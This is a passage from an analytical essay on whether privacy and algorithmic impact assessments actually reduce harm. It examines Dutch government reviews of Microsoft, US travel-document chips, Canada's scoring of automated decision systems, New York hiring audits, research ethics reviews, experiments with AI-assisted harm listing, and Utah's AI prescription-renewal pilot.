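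In July 2020, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* found six high risks in the browser and mobile versions of Office, and Microsoft promised measures against them. A study of Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, published in February 2022, found that Microsoft had remedied six high risks in those services. One risk remained, which was that the data could be accessed from the United States. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams*, organisations should therefore not keep sensitive personal data there unless they could encrypt it with keys they controlled.

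Jet de Ranitz, a Microsoft manager, acknowledged that the December 2024 Dutch assessment of a new product, the AI assistant 365 Copilot, had raised concerns based on four high risks (de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*). These counts do not form a trend, because each concerns a different product, and they reflect the assessor's ratings, not the number of people harmed.

The ministry's unit also commissioned Privacy Company to assess Google's office package, then called G Suite Enterprise. In 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator advised schools to stop using the package unless the problems were fixed before the new school year. Google agreed to new terms that summer, and like Snap, it conceded after a credible threat to halt use.

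The Dutch assessments differed in several ways from the ones practitioners complained about. The assessor worked for the buyer, so it had no reason to play down the seller's faults. The government published the findings, checked again after the seller promised improvements, and was too large a customer for Microsoft to ignore. Other pressures may have contributed to Microsoft's changes, such as the EU's new data protection law, which had taken effect only months before the first report. But the new terms Microsoft negotiated with the ministry are hard to attribute to anything except the assessments.

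Wairimu and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who writes "umbrella" assessments, which no single organisation commissions for its own use. These let negotiators describe a product's faults without exposing any one organisation that uses it to a fine. The same practitioner described using bargaining power to win audit rights, so that independent auditors could check, for instance, whether the seller deleted data on time. Small firms lack that power and may have to rely on the seller's own assessment, which another interviewee said was often deliberately vague.

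The government can document that Microsoft agreed to new terms and fixed faults. Showing that this reduced harm would be much harder, because people seldom learn that a company kept data about them, let alone suffer a loss they could trace to it. The best available measures for this type of harm are probably how much data is collected and how long it is kept, both of which an auditor can check.

### Two American agencies and one kind of chip

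Few organisations have the Dutch government's bargaining power, so it matters whether anything inside an organisation can make its assessments work. Bamberger and Mulligan compared two US agencies that planned to put radio chips in travel documents in the mid-2000s. These chips can be read without contact, so a stranger might collect a traveller's details unnoticed or identify Americans in a crowd. Both agencies had the same legal duty to assess privacy impacts, and both faced little supervision from the White House or Congress.

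| | State Department: US passports | Homeland Security: forms for foreign visitors (US-VISIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | One, less than two pages long | Two, of 8 and 33 pages |
| Treatment of the radio chip | No mention of it | Threats and safeguards set out in charts |
| Data on the chip | Personal details and photograph | An identifying number only |
| Person responsible for privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties | A dedicated chief privacy officer who reported to the department's head |
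| Outside opinion | Public comments on the proposed rule, after the assessment | Meetings with privacy and immigration groups about the assessment |

By January 2003, State Department staff had discussed the danger of strangers reading passport chips, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, some months after finishing the assessment. It proposed to leave the data unencrypted, reasoning that anyone could already read the same details on the printed page. Homeland Security's privacy officer incorporated outside groups' concerns into later versions of the assessment and into the design.

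Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to three things. First, Homeland Security's privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had status and independence. The department's head supported her, and she kept both the department and the White House from editing her assessments. Second, her staff had expertise in varied fields, including law and technology, and she placed some of them in the units that ran the programmes, where they could raise objections early. Third, she helped to set up an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which examined the department's plans when Congress did not. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties for the senior official in charge, and the civil servants who handled it had less authority.

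The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two programmes that differed in many ways. Homeland Security was a new department whose habits were still forming, and the strong assessment may have owed a lot to one unusually able official. The department lacked assessments for 76% of its systems in 2006, the worst figure Bamberger and Mulligan list, and GAO found that it had developed a data-mining tool without assessing the privacy risks. A strong privacy office could do a few assessments very well without reaching most of the department's systems. Some of the missing assessments may also be due to the many older agencies the department had absorbed.

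The better assessment did not lead to a safer chip, because Homeland Security abandoned the visitor scheme in 2007. The chips could not be used to confirm that the person leaving the country was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments and the scrutiny they attracted made this flaw much easier to discover. The system had also proved unreliable in tests at border crossings, so the department might well have dropped it even without the assessments.

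The passports improved without a strong privacy office. After outsiders criticised the proposal, the State Department added shielding to the cover, encryption, and a code that limits access to authorised readers. These changes protect every holder of the new passport, but the launch slipped by a year. The criticism came when the department was already deciding how to protect the radio chip, and the department never properly examined whether a passport needed one.

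## Algorithmic impact assessments: compliance and content

The best privacy assessments depended heavily on one able official or one very large customer. Canada's federal government tried to avoid relying on either by having departments fill in the same questionnaire for each new system that helps decide people's cases. The answers earn points, which determine the safeguards the department must adopt. Departments must also publish the completed forms, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

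Canada's rules on algorithmic impact assessments are in the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Secretariat sets management rules for the whole civil service. The directive covers software that makes, or helps an official make, decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a disability benefit. This includes software that uses no AI or only alerts the official to something unusual in a file. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt.

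### From answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and how many sources it draws on, are worth the most risk points (55). Questions about the effects on people are worth 52, and questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision make up the other 62.

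The impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Earning at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces a department's risk score by 15%.

This discount can move a system down a level. A system that scores 96 risk points, or 57%, is in Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. The table gives the main duties at each level under the 2023 text of the directive, which the Secretariat has since amended.

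| Duty | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of how the system works |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert, and two at Level IV |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Individual, with every refusal |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide |
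| Approval to launch | None | None | The department's top official at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |

In the example, the discount removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. The department might have earned the discount with audit trails and wide consultation. These are good practices, but they do not replace a person who can overrule a wrong refusal.

Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because departments get no points for safeguards they cannot confirm, but for risk questions it rewards ignorance. A department that never checked whether its system creates barriers for disabled people will get a lower risk score than one that checked and found some.

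### Scoring a work permit system

In September 2023 Canada's immigration department, IRCC, published a form for two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in the country. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), staff wrote the tools' rules by hand, without machine learning. The tools sort applications by complexity and approve eligibility for the simple ones. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

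The department's answers added up to 52 risk points:

| Area | Points | Main sources of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other computer systems (4) |
| Impact | 20 | Judgement or discretion involved (4), users in a different unit from the developers (4) |
| Project | 9 | Very high stakes (4), intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits (3) |
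| Decision | 1 | Type of service |

The maximum was then 126, according to an earlier version of the tool from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so the score was 41%, or Level II. The department earned 35 of 46 mitigation points, or 76%, two points short of a 15% discount. It lost most of the remaining 11 points by keeping its bias tests and data records unpublished and answering no to four privacy questions. The discount would have lowered the score to 35%, still Level II.

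The answers about harm hardly affected the result. Five questions asked how the system would affect people's rights, their equality and privacy, their health, their finances, and the environment. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five, scoring one point for each. If each step up the four-step scale adds one point, answering "very high" to all five would have raised the total to 67, or 53%, barely enough for Level III. The level depends much more on how the department handles data and organises the work.

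The department also agreed that the stakes of these decisions were very high but rated every effect on applicants as slight, which is hard to reconcile. It argued that the tools only approve people. That is a reasonable point about refusals, but it leaves out applicants whom the rules wrongly class as complex. They may wait longer than others, and the officer who handles their case sees the classification in a spreadsheet, though the department trains officers to ignore it. The department also checks whether officers agree with the tools' approvals, but that check cannot find people the tools should have approved and didn't.

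The form was apparently late too. The department used the past tense to describe posting a web notice "on the day that the tools were launched", so the tools were probably already running when it finished its answers.

### How many systems have a form?

Departments had published only five completed questionnaires by 2022, when Secretariat staff carried out their third review of the directive. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, attribute the low count to the exemption for older systems, the pandemic, and possibly some departments not knowing about the rule. Western University (2024) put the total at 18 in April 2024. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, put it at 22 by that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department. At least three more have followed. The Open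 Government Portal lists one from August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme and another for extensions of study permits. The third is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), for a system that helps with civil servants' pay.

The number of systems that need an algorithmic impact assessment is unknown. The closest thing to a list is Canada's federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025 with contributions from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production.

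Compliance may be better than a comparison of 25 forms with 160 systems in production suggests. Civil servants use 86% of the registered systems internally, and many of these translate, search or summarise documents without influencing a decision about anyone. The use of personal information is a rough guide to which systems matter. About 21% of the registered systems use it, and if the share is the same among those in production, about 34 of the 160 do. But the register does not give the data source for another 24%, and it covers only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

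The register also covers a different set of systems from the directive, because it lists only AI. Three of the first seven forms from the immigration department were for tools that use no AI. The register does include a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal data. That tool seems to need a form unless the agency acquired it before April 2020, but readers can't tell from the register whether it did. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the forms are meant to be public "and some are", and suggests that the register should link to them. If it did, and also showed whether the directive applies to each system, anyone could calculate the compliance rate.

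### What the government's own reviews found

The 2022 review found that departments had published some forms only after the systems were in use. This broke no rule, because the directive did not specify when to publish. Systems at Level II or above were subject to peer review by outside experts, but departments did not have to publish the peer reviews or finish them before launch, so the public could not tell whether an expert had raised objections. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive.

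Changes in 2023 formally closed both gaps. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must now publish the form and the findings of the peer review, in full or in summary, before launch. The directive now also covers systems that affect civil servants, such as hiring software.

A published peer review may still be incomplete. The assessment form for the immigration department's tool for sorting visa applications from abroad dates from January 2022, and the record of IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes a warning that the peer review does not cover everything the directive requires. Yet the department reported in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, that it had received a perfect score for compliance with the directive in the government's latest management assessment and that nobody in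 the department had been found in breach.

All seven forms listed in that reply resulted in a Level II rating, the highest at which software may decide alone and no senior official has to approve the launch. The explanation is probably innocent, since the tools resemble one another and the department says its officers still make the decisions. However, as with the "medium" ratings in privacy assessments, staff may have learned which answers keep a system below the next level. Independent scores for a few of the same systems would help settle the question.

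The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the government could not yet verify it. The review proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the rules and send it to the Secretariat before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly overview. The current guidance refers to a reporting duty under the same subsection number as the proposal, so the government seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal.

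Another proposal, more important for measuring harm, would require departments to record clients' complaints, unexpected effects, and each case in which an official overrode the system, and to use the records to correct problems. If departments published the override rate, readers would have the kind of figure that was missing from the FCA's account of its automated debt advice test. The same review proposed dropping the duty to release source code, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

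The forms seem to be improving. Benoit Deshaies, who oversees them at the Secretariat, told Kaye that they had got better over five years, though quality still varied. Computing staff with little background in law or human rights often filled in the early forms. His team can help, but departments don't have to ask. He is a co-author of the third review and has an interest in the scheme's success, so an independent grading of early and late forms would be better evidence.

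### An immigration lawyer's reading

William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, uses the immigration department's assessments in his work. They are his clients' main public source of information about software that can affect whether they may work in Canada or have to live apart from a spouse. Tao has criticised the process, but in March 2024 he was pleasantly surprised by an assessment for the country's international youth work programme. The department had attached its analysis of how the tool treats people of different sexes, ages and origins, which he called "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". Lawyers had previously asked for such analyses with little success. The analysis showed that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical examinations affect how the tool categorises an applicant.

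That helps a lawyer prepare a case. A client who knows that travel history counts can document it better, and a lawyer who suspects discrimination by nationality has a starting point for investigating it. The benefit came from the attachment, not the questionnaire's score. The work permit form describes the rules only in general terms, and the department says the rules themselves must stay secret to protect the immigration system.

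Tao has since become more worried about how much of the officer's work the tools do. He wrote a master's thesis on the subject, *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), and helped launch a non-profit group that monitors governments' use of AI in immigration, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. The group's work builds on access-to-information requests, which suggests that the forms don't answer lawyers' questions.

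Applicants without a lawyer get less from algorithmic impact assessments. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a University of Toronto study that compared the assessment of the visa tool with thousands of posts on immigration forums. The department's assessment emphasises safeguards and human oversight, while applicants on the forums compared bank balances, property and waiting times to guess why an officer had refused them. The study shows that these applicants were confused but does not establish that the decisions were wrong, and people who post on forums are probably more frustrated than the average applicant. But the directive requires a meaningful explanation with every refusal at Level II, and these applicants evidently did not feel they had received one.

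### Does any form record a changed or abandoned system?

Neither the work permit form nor the government's own reviews contain an example of a department changing or dropping a system because of its answers to the assessment. This is only weak evidence that departments never do so, because the procedure would hide most such cases.

Departments are supposed to fill in the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again just before launch, when they confirm that the answers match the system they built. Comparing the two versions would show what had changed, but departments publish only the second. If a team found a serious risk in the first version and removed it, the published form would have a low score and no record of the change.

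Abandoned systems are even harder to trace. A department must publish its assessment form before a system goes into production, so a team that abandons a system after seeing its score does not have to publish the form. The directive also excludes systems in test environments, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* proposed excluding those used only for research and experiments. These exclusions are sensible because nobody's case depends on such systems, but the public record therefore consists entirely of projects that went ahead.

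Changes might also show up in the consultation records. For the work permit tools, the department listed academics, unions, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner among the people it had consulted, but did not record what they said or whether it altered the tools as a result. The current questionnaire asks whether consultations raised concerns and how the department will deal with them, so newer forms may be more informative. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires a new form when a system is significantly modified after launch, though not for a security patch. Comparing old and new versions would show what changed, but not why.

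Researchers could request the unpublished first versions under Canada's access-to-information law. Comparing even 20 of them with the published versions would show how often the answers changed between design and launch, and in which direction. The assessment may have prevented harm if the risk score fell because the team cut the personal data or added a human check, but not if it fell because staff reworded an answer.

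### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City chose a narrower duty that is easier to check from outside. Under a 2021 law, an employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the software. The auditor measures results but does not have to predict harms or suggest safeguards, so the audit is not an impact assessment. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the software.

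The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues then had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The compliance rate could be much higher or lower, because the law applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that a recruiter's involvement takes it outside the law.

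In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. This was partly the city's fault, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the agency. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

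The gap between 1 and 17 is a reason for caution about official compliance figures everywhere, including the Canadian immigration department's perfect score. Complaints are an even less reliable measure here than in Utah's legal sandbox, because job seekers rarely learn why an employer rejected them.

Nobody has a list of the systems that the Canadian and New York rules cover. Employers in New York and departments in Canada decide whether their own software is covered, and both have reasons to decide that it isn't. A regulator could fix this by requiring every organisation that uses such software to register it and explain any claim that it is exempt. An inspector could then check a sample of the exemptions, which would take much less time than searching hundreds of websites.

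### Newer duties in Europe and the United States

Lawmakers have since written several broader assessment duties, but delayed or repealed some before they took effect. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027. It will overlap with the data protection impact assessment that many of these organisations must already do.

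Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made companies assess AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, at least once a year. The state postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the assessments and relies on notices, explanations and human review.

Since January 2026, California's privacy regulator has required businesses to carry out a risk assessment before they start certain risky uses of personal data, including automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began earlier, and they must send the regulator their first summaries by April 2028. The regulator will therefore know how many businesses claim to have done an assessment, a figure that Canada's Secretariat could not confirm after five years.

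American federal agencies have a duty closer to Canada's. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave them a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, which include testing before deployment and a written impact assessment. Agencies must stop using a system that falls short, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. This makes the memorandum stricter in principle than the Canadian directive. But the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, much like the privacy officials whose independence mattered so much in the passport and visitor schemes.

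## Surveys and experiments on whether assessment changes designs

Canada's published forms describe systems as they were at launch, so they rarely show what an assessment changed. Some researchers have instead asked designers whether an assessment affected their plans, and others have run experiments in which people get different templates or an AI assistant. Nearly all of this work is about AI.

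### A condition of research funding

In 2020 Stanford University began to require an impact statement from researchers applying for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The university already had an ethics board for experiments on people, but such boards consider risks to the participants and not to society, so they decline to review much AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the scheme, the Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and run.

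With their grant proposal, researchers submit a statement of at least a page on the harms the project could do to society, particular groups and other countries, and the measures the team will take against them. HAI first picks the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors from different fields then read each one, score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and sends some back with questions that the researchers must answer before HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

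The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all 6 large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, or 39% in total, and eventually supported every project. Any effect on harm therefore had to come from changes to the projects.

The commitments the panel accepted varied in strength. It asked one team, which was developing AI tutors, how they would avoid replacing teachers, and the team agreed to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher is in the room. Another team was developing sensors that detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. The team described how it would protect the data but said little about what would happen once a company sold the technology. It eventually promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers, which might influence other engineers but does not restrict a buyer.

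### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and got replies from 23. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The share was 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back.

The published percentages fit 26 respondents, about 15 of whom reported an influence. If so, roughly 55% of those whose proposals had passed at once also reported an influence, so the panel's questions made little difference to people's answers. Perhaps most of the influence comes from writing the statement, as the optimistic theory of assessment predicts. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. But respondents may also overstate the influence of a review that their funder requires.

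The figure was lower in interviews, where only 4 of 16 researchers could name something they had changed. Two described large changes, including an engineer whose team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Six others expected a change but were at too early a stage to name one, and five saw no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have mattered if the team had not already collected its data.

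Researchers from outside the scheme did the interviews, which makes the findings more credible, but nobody had recorded the applicants' plans from before they heard of the review. A few had applied because of the review and were probably more concerned about ethics than most. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned, but it suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only 6.

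The scheme has since grown to more than 160 proposals reviewed in five years, covering over $67 million of funding, according to Stanford HAI's letter to the US National Science Foundation, *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). The organisers classify the risks in every proposal, and the most common are bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). The letter does not update the 58% figure or report how many promised safeguards researchers put in place. The original design included a yearly check in each grant report, so the university may have the records to work this out.

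In one example from the letter, a team planned to predict which new chemicals are toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that the tool could help somebody develop poisons. It promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for more. The team consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which then began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Other projects can use that framework, so the benefit may reach beyond one team, although the letter does not say whether the tool itself changed.

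### Two versions of the same paper

Researchers can check for changes directly when early and late versions of a project are both public. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, and lets reviewers flag them for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers from 2022 to 2026. They traced 446 that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

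In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding more discussion of limitations. Only 76 papers (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, such as by removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or getting an ethics board's approval.

The flags may have caused fewer than 17% of the papers to change, because projects develop between submissions anyway and Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. The figure also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and accepted papers, which authors may have had to change to satisfy reviewers before acceptance.

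Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Developers' mitigation promises have the same weakness. Nishi and colleagues propose reviewing ethics before researchers collect data and requiring authors to tell the next conference about earlier flags.

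Stanford's panel reviews projects earlier than a conference reviewer does and controls their funding, so it should have more effect. Yet 58% of researchers reported a change in its survey, and only 25% did when interviewers asked for specifics. I would treat the 58% as the share who found the exercise worthwhile, and the 25% as a rough estimate of how many changed something.

### Access to medical images in Britain

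A public body can also make an assessment a condition of access to data. The NHS AI Lab, which promoted AI in England's health service, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans for research and for training medical products. It asked the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI, to design an algorithmic impact assessment for applicants. According to techUK's *Event round-up*, the designers reviewed the literature, interviewed twenty stakeholders and refined the process in stages.

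The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) describes a process for applicants seeking access to data. They first work through the possible harms themselves, then discuss them at a workshop that brings in outside views. A committee uses the assessment when deciding whether to grant access. The assessment is then published, and the team has to keep it up to date. This process addresses two common weaknesses of privacy assessments, because applicants have to hear outside views and the committee that reads the assessment can refuse access.

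The NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI* says that the assessment "is being trialled" for existing image collections, such as a national database of chest scans from Covid-19 patients. According to the Lab's slides, the trial began in spring 2022. No results seem to have been published, so it is unclear how many teams completed an assessment, or whether any team changed its product or failed to get the data. The trial could have produced unusually good evidence, because each applicant would have written down its risks before the workshop and the committee could have compared that draft with the final version.

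### Experiments with templates and AI assistants

Experiments can show whether a template or an AI assistant makes people notice more harms, because the researchers decide who gets which. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested an assistant that suggests uses, affected people and possible harms while someone writes instructions for an AI model. They randomly gave 42 Google employees the full assistant, a simpler version or a written guide based mainly on Microsoft's existing resources. Before and after using what they were given, participants worked without help to list the harms a text summariser might cause.

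People who had used the full assistant listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. People who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The gains from both versions of the assistant were very large and lasted after it was taken away, at least for the rest of the session.

It is much less certain whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, who did not know which tool each person had used, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the averages did not change significantly. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a fall in quality.

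Volunteers for such studies tend to care about the subject already. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to avoid this by advertising a study of how to evaluate machine learning and screening out the keenest applicants. The 29 practitioners who took part each filled in part of Microsoft's impact assessment template for one of their own projects. They did the first task without help, and for the second they saw either plain AI-written stories about possible harms or vivid ones, designed to be surprising and severe. In one vivid story, maintenance software neglects a rarely used lift until it traps a disabled employee for hours.

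| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The vivid stories made people think for longer and more widely, though some of the extra time went on reading. A dramatic story can also draw attention to a very unlikely harm. The vivid stories scored slightly lower for relevance than the plain ones in an evaluation. The few participants who already championed responsible AI gained little from either kind.

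Two months later, Nahar and colleagues also emailed 25 participants to ask whether they had made any changes, and nine replied. All six respondents from the vivid-story group described changes, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection or adding safety checks on training data. None of the three from the plain-story group had made a specific change. No other experiment here comes as close to measuring a design change, but the replies are unverified, and people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer.

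Other experiments have measured the quality of the assessment document. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise either a structured template or an AI-assisted version of it to assess one of two imaginary products. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks identified by the AI-assisted group scored 5.1 for relevance, against 4.1 for the template group. The AI-assisted group's safeguards scored 4.4 for how well they addressed the risks, against 3.4. The second gap matters more because it is the difference between slightly agreeing and slightly disagreeing that the plan would work.

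The two groups found their versions equally useful, even though one produced much better assessments. They also rated 78% of their own safeguards as effective, while the experts' average rating for both groups combined was just below "slightly agree". These results are another reason to discount satisfaction scores like the ICO's. No group worked without a template, so the study measures the effect of the AI but not of the template.

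*PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of an official American privacy worksheet with multiple-choice questions written by AI, such as how long a product keeps its data. In a test with 24 people, those using the questions identified 47% more of the key design decisions in 73% less time. Identifying these decisions is useful, but it makes a product safer only if someone then improves the design, for example by keeping data for less time.

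AI can also draft the whole assessment. *PIA-Bench* (2026) compares the privacy risks and safeguards listed by AI models with those in expert-written assessments, and finds the AI's text consistently harder to read. Better models may fix that. But regulators can now infer from a specific, well-argued assessment that somebody thought about the product, and once software can produce one in minutes, they will have to check the product itself.

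### Longer lists and fewer injuries

Real workplaces are less favourable to assessment than these experiments. Before running their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing staff at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI practices. Its governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if she had to. Making them compulsory might not help much, because participants in the experiment whose employers already required such assessments still listed only superficial harms after reading the plain stories.

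People who find a harm may not be able to act on it. One participant in the experiment by Lee and colleagues said that managers decide whether to fix a privacy risk or launch anyway. Another said that developers' reports would never reach managers, because developers would not want to admit they had missed something. An assistant that finds more risks could make this worse by giving staff more to hide.

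Only a small share of the harms added to a list may lead to a safer product, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an assistant helps each team list three more harms, one of which is a real danger the team would otherwise have missed. If teams act on 17% of such warnings, the share of flagged papers that changed their methods, about one team in six will make a useful change. That could still be well worth half an hour of each team's time, but the effect is far smaller than the experiments suggest.

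No randomised study seems to have tested whether an impact assessment reduces harm after launch. The experiments measured only lists, documents or answers to a short follow-up survey, and Stanford required every applicant to go through its review, so there was no comparison group. A trial would also need to be large. If one project in five caused a recorded harm within two years and a good assessment halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford's panel took five years to review 160.

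A large company that launches hundreds of AI features a year could run the trial much sooner. Every team could still fill in the standard assessment form, and a lottery could decide which teams also faced an expert panel with the power to delay the launch. The company could then compare the two groups' complaints and incidents per thousand users, which it probably already records.

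## AI sandboxes in operation: Utah's prescription pilot and the EU schemes

Utah has gone further than those experiments by testing an AI system on real patients. Since January 2026, the state has let a chatbot decide whether to renew people's prescriptions, and it plans to have doctors check less of its work as evidence builds up. Few other sandboxes come as close to releasing an AI agent in stages.

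Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for companies testing AI in any industry. The office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The prescription pilot belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

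### What the state waived

A prescription renewal normally needs a licensed clinician's approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out an exception. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting AI renew prescriptions, or discipline doctors whose names appear on those renewals, as long as the doctors had no direct contact with the patient. These protections last 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either side can end them at any time.

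A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case looks complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

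The contract lists 192 drugs, and the state later removed one. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes birth control pills, vitamins and ordinary painkillers. The system may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The list excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics.

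Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used, and how to complain to the state. Each month it reports how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it becomes aware of it. A patient who faints because a blood pressure drug has become too strong for them may never connect the fainting with the renewal, so the company may not hear about it.

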